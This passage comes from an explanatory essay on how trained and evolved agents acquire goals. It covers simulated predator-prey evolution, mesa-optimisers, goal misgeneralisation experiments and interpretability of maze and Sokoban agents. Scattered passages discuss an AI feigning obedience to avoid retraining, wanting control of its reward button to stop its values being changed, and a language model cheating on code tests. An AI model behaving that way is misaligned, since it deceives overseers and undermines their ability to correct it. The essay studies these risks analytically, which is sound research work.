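They examined this idea in one of the runs where fear was more common. About halfway through, the prey split into two lineages. One lineage mostly had a positive reward for seeing predators and lived in larger groups, while the other was more fearful and solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became more numerous. The same pressure to survive can therefore produce opposite rewards, but five runs are too few to estimate how often each would become more common.

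Both fear and the attraction to other prey became stronger when predators had wider mouths and could catch prey more easily. Less intuitively, extra food led to more predators and fewer prey, and most of the prey had a positive reward for seeing predators. But extinctions were so common in this setting that the researchers analysed only five of thirteen runs, and the populations that died out may have evolved differently.

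In another version, the researchers replaced the predators with fixed pits. An agent that fell into one lost ten units of energy, as much as it got from ten items of food. In all five runs where the population did not go extinct, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. Food tended to collect around the pits, so seeing a pit was a sign of food nearby. Many agents died there, but a good forager could survive three or four falls.

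The predators also evolved rewards, which could become too strong for their own survival. In one run with wide-mouthed predators, the rewards for eating and for seeing prey both rose to high levels. The prey population then collapsed and the predators died out. Among the five wide-mouthed populations that lasted, only one had positive rewards for both, and the average reward for eating was negative. Kanagawa and Doya think these lower rewards may have kept the predators from exhausting their food supply.

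Ackley had seen something similar in his own simulated world. According to *Out of Control*, a book that covers artificial evolution, he edited the genes of his evolved agents so that they would use resources they had overlooked. The edited agents did better individually, but their population stayed so small that he doubted it would last more than 300 generations. So even selection on survival doesn't always favour agents that gather as much as they can.

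### Surviving to reproduce and surviving to score

It is not surprising that agents in these worlds evolve rewards for food and often a fear of predators, because these help agents survive and reproduce, which the outer loop selects for. An agent that survives a dangerous moment may have more offspring, but one that dies cannot. Survival therefore never reduces an agent's own future offspring, although its death could help its relatives.

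When designers train agents on a task score, the pressure to survive depends on the task. It is the difference that survival makes to later rewards:

Δ = E[later return if the agent survives] − E[later return if it dies]

In the foraging world with γ = 0.99, Δ just after a meal is the same 9.5 points as before. If the designers gave one point only for the first item of food, Δ would be zero once the agent had eaten, and training would not favor staying alive after that. Δ can also be negative, as in the Capture the Flag situations where being tagged helps. So ordinary training selects for survival only where survival raises the score. We can't learn from simulations of birth and death how often it does.

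These simulations also don't show agents coming to value survival itself. Kanagawa and Doya's reward functions had no input for staying alive or having offspring, so selection could only shape rewards for things like food and the sight of predators. Survival is also only part of fitness. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning worked against evolution in their simulated population until they gave agents a specific reward for mating.

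The evolved rewards are proxies that work because of particular facts about the world in which they evolved, and this carries over to other kinds of training. For example, if an agent that gets reward from poison eats whatever it comes across, and there are three items of normal food for every item of poison, it gains about 2.5 units of energy from every four items. (Kanagawa and Doya say in one place that poison takes away 0.4 units and in another that it takes away 0.6.) If the proportions were reversed, the agent would lose between 0.2 and 0.8 units from every four items, even before counting the energy it spends on moving, but it would still get reward from each item it ate.

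More learning might only make this agent better at finding poison. The population could recover if agents with a lower reward for poison left more offspring, but that would take generations, and the population might die out first.

Other agents can cause the same problem even if the physical environment stays the same. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so there is no clear point at which their reward functions would settle. For example, a prey animal that likes the sight of predators may be fairly safe in a large group but in much more danger once its neighbours have evolved to live alone.

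## How an objective can form inside a trained network

Kanagawa and Doya could see directly what their simulated animals found rewarding, because each animal's reward weights were a short list of numbers. Most trained agents have no such list, so if an agent pursues a goal, the cause is somewhere in the same parameters that let it see and move.

Hubinger and colleagues describe one way an objective could form inside a trained network. Training searches for parameters that earn a high return, and it may find a network that itself searches through possible plans and chooses those that score well on an internal criterion. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its criterion a *mesa-objective*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training, not one that a person wrote.

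### When a network might learn to search

A simple game like noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why more varied tasks may be different. Training has P bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning the agent's responses to each of N kinds of situation, or on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation the agent faces. Building the procedure costs f(x) bits. The best choice is then

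x* = arg maxₓ [(P − f(x))/N + x]

For illustration, suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With ten kinds of situation, the best search procedure supplies 5 bits and raises the total for each situation from 100 to 102.5 bits. With fifty kinds, it supplies 25 bits and raises the total from 20 to 32.5 bits.

Rivals that keep learning probably make an agent more likely to form an internal objective, because they keep putting it in situations it hasn't met before. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that an agent that has to reason about people, who pursue goals, could reuse the mechanisms for that reasoning to pursue goals of its own. The same might be true of an agent that has to reason about rivals that plan.

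The model leaves out a serious obstacle. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may earn no more reward than having none, so training might never produce a complete one. The model also assumes that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy, which makes tuned habits look worse than they usually are.

### Why the criterion may differ from the reward

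If a network does search, training affects its criterion only indirectly:

θ* = arg max_θ E[R(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, R for the return under the training reward, O for the learned objective that the parameters encode, and π_θ for the policy that maximises O. Training compares values of R without measuring O, so it selects O only indirectly. The outer loop in Capture the Flag selected reward tables in the same way.

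Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that gets reward when a lamp lights, ten seconds after a button is pressed. Someone reading the training record could tell from the delay that the lamp earns the reward, not the button. But an agent that wants the button pressed and an agent that wants the lamp lit will both press as often as they can, so training gives them the same score.

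When a proxy and the real objective earn the same reward in training, other factors determine which one the agent learns, and several of them favour proxies. Proxies can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. The thirst penalty spared Singh and colleagues' agent a similar calculation. Simplicity also favours proxies, because they far outnumber faithful objectives and some are likely to be simpler. The order of learning may matter too. To pursue the real objective through a proxy, an agent has to know how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the reward, but to pursue the proxy for its own sake it needs only the first. Training might therefore produce an agent that pursues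 proxies competently first and correct its objective later, if at all.

Designers could penalise long computations to discourage internal search. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that if search appears anyway, the same penalty would favour objectives that take little computation to evaluate.

How much these arguments matter depends on what the agent can observe. Early humans couldn't see their genes, but a foraging agent sees its food and gets its point as it eats. "Eat food" is about as simple and as easy to check as "keep energy up", so neither argument gives much reason to expect training to produce the second. They are stronger when the designers reward something remote, like the result of a match five minutes later. Both arguments are about what training would tend to produce, and Hubinger and colleagues expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

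### Eating for the wrong reason

Hubinger and colleagues call an agent with such an unreliable objective *pseudo-aligned*. They distinguish several ways this can happen, all of which are possible in the foraging world.

In the simplest case, *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the learned objective produces reward as a side effect. A forager that wanted to keep the patch bare would eat each item as it ripened and earn a point every time. If it could uproot the plants, it would do that instead, and no more food would grow.

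In *instrumental alignment*, the causation is reversed, and earning reward serves the learned objective. A forager whose learned objective was a high energy level would eat because eating is its only source of energy. If the grid also had a charging point, the forager might use that instead and never eat again.

Both are special cases of *proxy alignment*, where the same action increases both the reward and the learned objective. For example, blocking the path to the patch starves an agent's rivals and leaves more food for the agent. A forager that wanted its rivals gone would therefore block the path, and would eat well as a result.

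In *approximate alignment*, the agent has roughly the right objective, but its network can't represent it exactly. For example, a forager might value whatever its network classifies as food, which might sometimes include a fallen leaf.

In *suboptimality alignment*, an agent with the wrong objective behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a forager might want as much uneaten food on the grid as possible, but falsely believe that eating makes the plants grow back faster. It would eat as keenly as any other forager at first, but its behaviour would get worse once it understood how plants grow.

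Survival is a natural candidate for a proxy because it fits both of the first two patterns. Eating keeps a forager alive, and the forager has to be alive to eat again.

### Goals upstream and downstream of reward

Richard Ngo makes a related distinction between goals upstream of reward and goals downstream of it. Getting food is an upstream goal, because pursuing it causes high reward. Surviving the training process is a downstream goal, because high reward helps to achieve it. Surviving here means that the designers keep the policy and further updates don't change what it pursues, not that the agent stays alive on the grid.

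An agent that values food and an agent that eats only to survive training could behave identically as long as the rules stay the same. If the designers began to reward leaving food alone, the agent that values food would keep eating until training had changed its parameters, while the other would stop as soon as it understood the new rule. If training ended, the agent that values food would keep eating, and the other would no longer have a reason to eat.

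Training can also correct an upstream goal more easily than a downstream one. Once valuing food no longer increases reward, each update weakens that goal. A downstream goal gives the agent a reason to score well under any reward, so training has nothing to penalise, and the agent might feign obedience while designers tried to retrain it. Ngo and colleagues warn that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward. To do this, however, an agent has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, and a simple forager observes nothing from which it could learn either.

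### Reward as reinforcement

All of this treats a trained agent as something with an objective, and asks which one. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from what reward does to a network. In the kind of algorithm he has in mind, each action leads to an update of the form

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

where α is the learning rate and A measures how much better than expected things went after the agent took action a in state s. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely in that state. Reward enters only through A, as a multiplier on that change. Nothing in the formula gives the agent a concept of reward, let alone a desire for it.

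Suppose a foraging agent walks to a patch because part of its network responds to ripe food. The food earns a point, and the training update makes the agent more likely to approach ripe food. If a lever gave points without any food, reward couldn't strengthen lever-pulling in an agent that had never pulled it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect ordinary training to produce many of them.

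His essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of these algorithms in general. An update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, sometimes by changing parts of the network that had little to do with the original choice. The corrected version still supports a view of agents as bundles of habits, each tied to the circumstances in which it was trained. A forager might approach food when it is near and block the path when a rival comes close, with no overall objective connecting the two habits.

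Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because selection favours everything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things.

This is a good reason not to assume that agents will seek reward, but it doesn't imply that they will have the goals their designers intended. Turner expects agents to pursue something that went along with reward in the past. Quintin Pope adds in a note to the essay that an AI would probably want control of its own reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So even if Turner is right, an agent could have reasons to protect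 itself.

Critics have mostly disputed how far the argument reaches. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, agreed that agents don't optimise reward by definition, but later stressed that they may well do so in practice. His example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that cheated on the tests meant to check its code. This is some evidence for his view, although a model that cheats on a test might be aiming to pass the test rather than to get the reward that follows. According to Turner, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, described reinforcement learning as training agents to maximise reward and rejected his objection. One commenter suggested that the two were discussing different things, since training can search for policies with high reward without producing a policy that itself seeks high reward.

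*Two Notions of a Goal*, a response from December 2025, separates the target states that guide an agent's actions from the success metrics that shape its learning. If an agent stops learning when it is deployed, target states still guide its actions, but success metrics no longer shape it. In people, and in any agent that never stops learning, both processes go on at once.

The algorithm also matters. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues consider a design in which a built-in planner searches for plans and a separate part learns to predict reward. In that design, predicted reward does determine what the agent does. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* gives *inner alignment* a slightly different meaning for such designs, namely that the learned value function's estimate of a plan agrees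 with the plan's eventual reward. Turner also excluded language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so may already represent reward in ways that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

### What behaviour leaves open

Some people think it is a mistake to ask what an agent "really" wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. On this view, "the forager wants food" is true to the extent that it is useful. Without limits, the idea applies even to a bottle cap, which, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They call the objective that seems to explain a system's behaviour its *behavioural objective*, and distinguish it from any criterion the system uses internally.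 *Utility ≠ Reward*, an introduction to their work based on a 2019 talk, likewise distinguishes systems that have been optimised from systems that are optimising.

The useful-description view is reasonable for a familiar grid, where any description that fits the forager's behaviour will predict it well. The view is less helpful on an unfamiliar grid, because whether "wants food" or "wants to live" still predicts the behaviour there depends on how the forager's network works. Predicting what the forager will do therefore also requires considering the network's internals.

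*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. In its basic form it assumes that the agent acts optimally, and looks for a reward function R under which the agent could never gain by doing something else:

Q_R(s, a) ≤ V_R(s) for every state s and action a

V_R(s) is the return the agent's policy gets from state s, and Q_R(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and then going back to the policy. Many reward functions pass this test, and some of the differences between them are harmless. Take the forager's reward r, and add a term for its energy e:

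r′ₜ = rₜ + γeₜ₊₁ − eₜ

A forager with 5 units of energy that eats an item will finish the step with 14. With γ = 0.99, it gets 8.86 points for energy and only 1 for food, so it looks like an agent that cares mostly about energy. But when we add up the discounted rewards, the energy terms from successive steps cancel. Since energy is zero at death, the new return is just

G′ = G − e₀

and no action can change the starting energy e₀. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order, however the world changes. This is one of the shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell identified.

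The dangerous ambiguity is between goals, such as food and survival, that fit the same training but would lead to different behaviour if the world changed. A longer record of that training can't show which goal the agent has. Assuming that the agent behaves optimally can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Someone who thought the forager with the false belief about plants was fully informed would conclude that it wanted to eat. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that differences between an agent's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

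Experimenters can distinguish between some possible objectives by changing the environment, as in behavioural tests like CoinRun. Each test rules out some objectives but leaves all those that would produce the behaviour seen so far. Researchers can also keep the environment the same and change a single quantity inside the network. Being able to read "food to the left" from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, shows that the information is there. If researchers change it to "food to the right" and the agent turns right, they also know that the network uses it.

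### Redirecting a maze-solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner proposed and supervised. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode.

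The team put the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model using only three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team controlled for walking distance, so cheese seems to have attracted the agent more when it looked close. This fits Turner's idea that goals depend on circumstances better than it fits a single fixed objective.

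About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers found by eye that 11 of them tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

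They then set one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edit, but this control was only partial. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the probabilities of the steps leading to each target square averaged 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track cheese.

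Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but the edits may have changed where the agent perceived cheese without changing its attraction to cheese. The team's other experiments give this second reading some support. The team recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference while the agent was running, the agent became less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving just as if it couldn't see it. Adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit for the corner drew the agent towards the corner when added, but didn't keep the agent away when subtracted. If the network had a simple setting for how much the agent valued each place, we would expect both adding and subtracting to work.

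### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The maze experiments didn't look for planning. Sokoban is better suited to studying it, because players have to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The agent's designers gave it only a network that runs three layers of computation three times before each move, with no model of the rules and no planning procedure.

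Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would arrive at the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate over those steps.

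To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to direct it towards the long one. Editing the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of levels and push the box the long way in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for edits based on random probes. Editing the first layer worked less well for boxes, with a success rate of 56.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for random probes.

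The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It is mostly examples where the agent seems to plan an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to another. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports strong evidence that a network of the same design represents a plan and acts on it, but very limited evidence of search and no sign of a mechanism that compares the value of different plans.

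Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. In their network, 59 channels each stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. Removing the stored contents of these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels removed.

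The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers got an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They also found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks trained separately.

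This looks a lot like search, but it only partly matches Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicit objective that scores the options. Taufeeque and colleagues describe no internal score for how good a complete plan is. The targets shape the plan because paths start from them. If that is typical, researchers who look for a reward function inside a network may not find one, even when the network clearly plans towards something.

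AI agents have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents the trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the original paper or access to the web. On average, the group recovered 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 findings. They did best at probing and less well at interventions, and missed that the player plans from both ends. The underlying models may have seen the paper in training, but the same models recovered under 20 per cent of the findings in other research set-ups, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. Chung also worked on the original study, so the check is not fully independent.

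The Sokoban player plans towards the targets its designers intended. The maze-solver is drawn to a corner, which its designers didn't intend, but Mini and colleagues didn't test whether it plans its way there. Neither agent had rivals or could starve, so these experiments couldn't have shown a learned objective of survival even if such objectives form easily.

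## Experiments in which agents learned a correlated goal

The maze-solver that headed for an empty corner came from experiments that began in 2021. Until then, the claim that a capable agent could end up with the wrong goal had rested mostly on arguments and thought experiments. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they believed were the first demonstrations of this in trained agents. They called these cases "objective robustness failures". When they revised the paper in 2022, with Langosco as first author, they adopted the term *goal misgeneralisation* from Shah, Varma and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) added several more cases.

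### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Let R be the training reward, R′ some other reward function, and π_R the policy that maximises R. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition. An agent with policy π shows goal misgeneralisation if there is an R′ for which

in training: π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′

in the new situations: π ≈ π_R′, but π differs from π_R

Almost any behaviour fits some R′, so Koch and colleagues adopt the intentional stance and count R′ as the agent's goal only if it helps to predict what the agent does. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count it as capable if it could learn the task there faster than an agent starting from scratch.

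An agent that fails this way scores poorly, unlike one that exploits a faulty reward. A forager that guards an empty patch earns nothing, whereas the foragers that pushed food off the grid would score well.

Loss of competence also lowers the score, so it is harder to rule out. The revised paper by Koch and colleagues tests for it with a method that Laurent Orseau and others had developed in 2018. The method compares two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is heading for some particular square, with occasional random moves. In the other, it is a "device" that chooses each move by a fixed rule from whatever is directly in front of it. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

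P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / [p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)]

The researchers generated paths on a 20 × 20 grid to illustrate each kind of failure. Paths straight to the goal's former location scored 0.9999, the same as paths to the real goal. Paths from a policy that had memorised one route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. The method can therefore detect that an agent is pursuing a goal even when the goal is wrong, at least in such clear cases. But it needs a list of goals the agent might have, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds. Koch and colleagues also note that the method is not naturally suited to systems of several agents.

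### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it was in the way.

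The researchers counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. The second kind became much rarer when the coin was placed randomly in as few as 2 per cent of training levels. The researchers also tested an agent that another group had trained on the ordinary game. It ran past the coin too, so the result was not specific to one training run.

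Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that ignored the screen and switched at random between three ways of moving right. They think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was good at avoiding hazards. They also show the agent jumping against the final wall while a coin it had missed is visible behind it.

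The later study used a different baseline from the original, so the failure rates of the two studies are not comparable. Two of the researchers also worked for the company whose remedy they were testing, and a poor result for the ordinary agent made that remedy look better. Even so, their agent failed in the same way as the earlier ones.

Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to keep moving right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions. They also checked whether the wrong goal extended to the *critic*, the part of the system that learns the value function and helps train the policy. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference.

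The critic had also learned a proxy. It had learned to assign high value to being next to the end wall, where the coin had been in training, whereas the policy had learned roughly to move right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the critic's value estimate peaked just before it, but the agent carried on through all 114 times it reached the wall.

An agent's value estimates may not reveal what it pursues. A critic that gave high values to safe states would show that safety had predicted reward, but the policy might be pursuing something else.

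CoinRun provides little evidence about survival. The agent avoids monsters because a collision ends the episode before it can reach the coin, and the experiment did not include a choice between staying alive and reaching the end of the level.

### Corners and colours

The same team trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. According to Mini and colleagues, the team trained fifteen maze networks in all, each with cheese in a top-right area of a different size. The network that Mini and colleagues examined had trained with cheese that varied a little in position, and it still reached the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. An agent can therefore pursue a proxy only some of the time, and a little variety in training may be enough to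 make it do so less often.

In a third experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. Its training gave it no reason to prefer either, so this counts as a failure only if the designers wanted gems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where agents' choices usually depended more on an object's shape than its colour. The feature an agent learns to pursue seems to depend on details of the images and the network, so a proxy is hard to predict from the reward alone.

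### More keys than chests

A game called Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed and Koch and colleagues built, bears more directly on resources. An agent in a maze picks up keys by touching them. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward, one unit per chest, so with K keys and C chests the most an agent can earn is

min(K, C)

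In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal partly because it picked up keys more often than it earned rewards.

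They also report that the agent earned much less in the test mazes. That is weak evidence by itself, because a maze with fewer chests offers less reward. The detours are better evidence. It would help to compare the agent's routes with those of two hand-written programs that are as efficient as possible, one at collecting keys and the other at opening chests.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues wrote their own version of the game. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests. The test levels had ten keys and three chests, so seven keys were useless. Agents trained in the standard way again did well at collecting keys but badly at earning reward.

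More surprisingly, the wrong goal persisted until about 10 per cent of the training levels had surplus keys, and a rebuilt version of the corner maze had a similar threshold. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in a share α of levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α in average return. When α is 0.01, correcting the goal can therefore raise the average return by at most 0.01.

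This is the clearest case of an agent that keeps gathering a resource after it has enough. Scarcity in training produced the behaviour even though the agent had no rivals and could not starve.

### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster attacks it. The agent can also pick up shields, which absorb an attack and destroy the monster. They trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, which were so short that monsters were nearly always present, and then tested it in episodes of 200 steps. Late in these longer episodes the monsters were gone, but the agent kept collecting shields. Agents trained on 200-step episodes did this much less. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting apples and shields.

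Of these experiments, this one comes closest to self-protection. But the training reward directly penalised attacks on the agent, so protecting itself was part of its task. The experiment shows that the agent kept taking a precaution after the danger had gone, not that it came to value its own safety because safety helped it get apples.

In another experiment, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continually, with no separate test phase. At first it is so clumsy that trees remain plentiful, and chopping as fast as it can is the best policy. As it gets better at chopping, it keeps chopping as fast as it can and nearly wipes out the trees. The trees slowly return, and the agent eventually learns to harvest them sustainably. If it had cut down the last tree in a world where trees could not grow back from zero, it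 could not have recovered.

This agent may merely have been ignorant, since it had never seen what happens when trees run short. It needed new experience before it could harvest sustainably, so it is unclear whether it had the capability that the definition requires. The example is also poor evidence of hoarding, because an agent that valued having trees would have left them standing.

The experiment does show that a learned goal can stop leading to reward even if nobody changes the environment. The agent reached unfamiliar situations because it became more skilled. When several agents learn together, each one's progress could also put the others in unfamiliar situations.

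In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the learner had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing it for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the learner learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The learner followed this partner too and kept losing reward, even though its inputs included the reward it was getting. In a separate test, they turned the learner's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. The learner lost competence in this test but not when its partner was replaced, because following the new partner took as much skill as following the expert.

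Researchers designed most of the environments in this section to produce the failure, so these experiments show that it can happen but not how often it does. The partner-following case is an exception, because the failure appeared in an existing agent without researchers trying to produce it. That case doesn't involve survival or resources, but it shows that an agent can come to rely on another agent's behavior as a proxy for reward. The partner followed a script and neither learned nor competed with the learner.

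### Picking things up or possessing them

The agents' pursuit of keys and shields may reflect a habit of walking up to certain objects and touching them, which is a simpler explanation than a desire for resources. In the mazes with few keys, every key the agent touched could open a chest, so training kept reinforcing "go to the nearest key" and rarely discouraged it. This habit requires no notion of owning anything. An agent that wanted to have keys would take much the same route, so the route does little to show which explanation is right.

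The game displays the agent's keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and Koch and colleagues saw the agent occasionally spend the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This suggests that the agent had a habit of moving towards the sight of keys rather than a goal of owning them, because it already had the keys it was chasing.

The rules of the game are also evidence against the agent wanting only to have keys. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that cared only about keeping its keys would avoid chests and get no reward, and training would discourage that behavior. An agent could still value both keys and chests, or it could collect keys to open chests but not have learned when to stop collecting.

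A language model agent has shown similar behaviour, although the agent learned it in a very different way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an agent that always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to unlock a door. In another version of the task, the key had no use but still influenced what the agent did. The paper tentatively suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association is closer to a habit than to a wish to own keys.

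A simple way to distinguish the two explanations would be to scatter dummy keys that vanish on touch and never enter the inventory. An agent with a habit of touching keys would keep touching them, while an agent whose goal was to possess keys should stop once it detected that its collection was not growing. The test requires an agent that can learn from earlier events in an episode, so it would not work on the networks in the original experiments, which had no memory.

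A more demanding test would use an agent with memory and teach it two things separately. In some mazes, it would learn that thieves steal keys from its inventory. In others, with no keys or thieves, it would learn to pull a lever that shuts a door on a pursuing monster. The experimenters would then put ten keys in its inventory and place it in a maze with a thief, a lever, and no chests or loose keys in view.

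That maze would have no keys to pick up, so a habit of collecting them would not lead the agent to pull the lever, but wanting to keep the keys it had would give it a reason to. The experimenters would also test the agent in the same maze without any keys. If it pulled the lever just as often, it would only be reacting to a pursuer. If it pulled the lever more often when it had keys, that would be good evidence that it was protecting them. The absence of a difference would be harder to interpret, because the agent might want to keep its keys but fail to combine the two lessons.

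### Preferences that outlast their training

The early experiments mostly used one round of training and one or two changes to the world. Brown and Young worked on a much larger scale. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained one point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with a different object. After training, Brown and Young tested each agent a hundred times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

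For each agent, they gave every object a score s and checked how well the scores predicted its choices:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Across 108 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences between these objects were largely consistent, although nothing in their training had required this.

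After the second round, agents still valued the features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second round no longer rewarded those features. When both objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value red strongly and rings only weakly. Reversing the order of the rounds could change the final preferences considerably.

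If the same is true of resources, an agent that learned to gather keys in an early stage of training might keep gathering them after a later stage stopped rewarding it. Brown and Young did not test this, and their agents chose between coloured shapes that had no practical use.

Consistent preferences also do not show whether an agent has a habit or a desire, because an agent drawn to red things and to crosses, without representing any outcome, could score consistently too. Brown and Young predicted much of their agents' behaviour from the training history alone, using a model that had a few adjustable parameters and was based partly on theories of how animals learn associations.

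### The missing experiment with rivals

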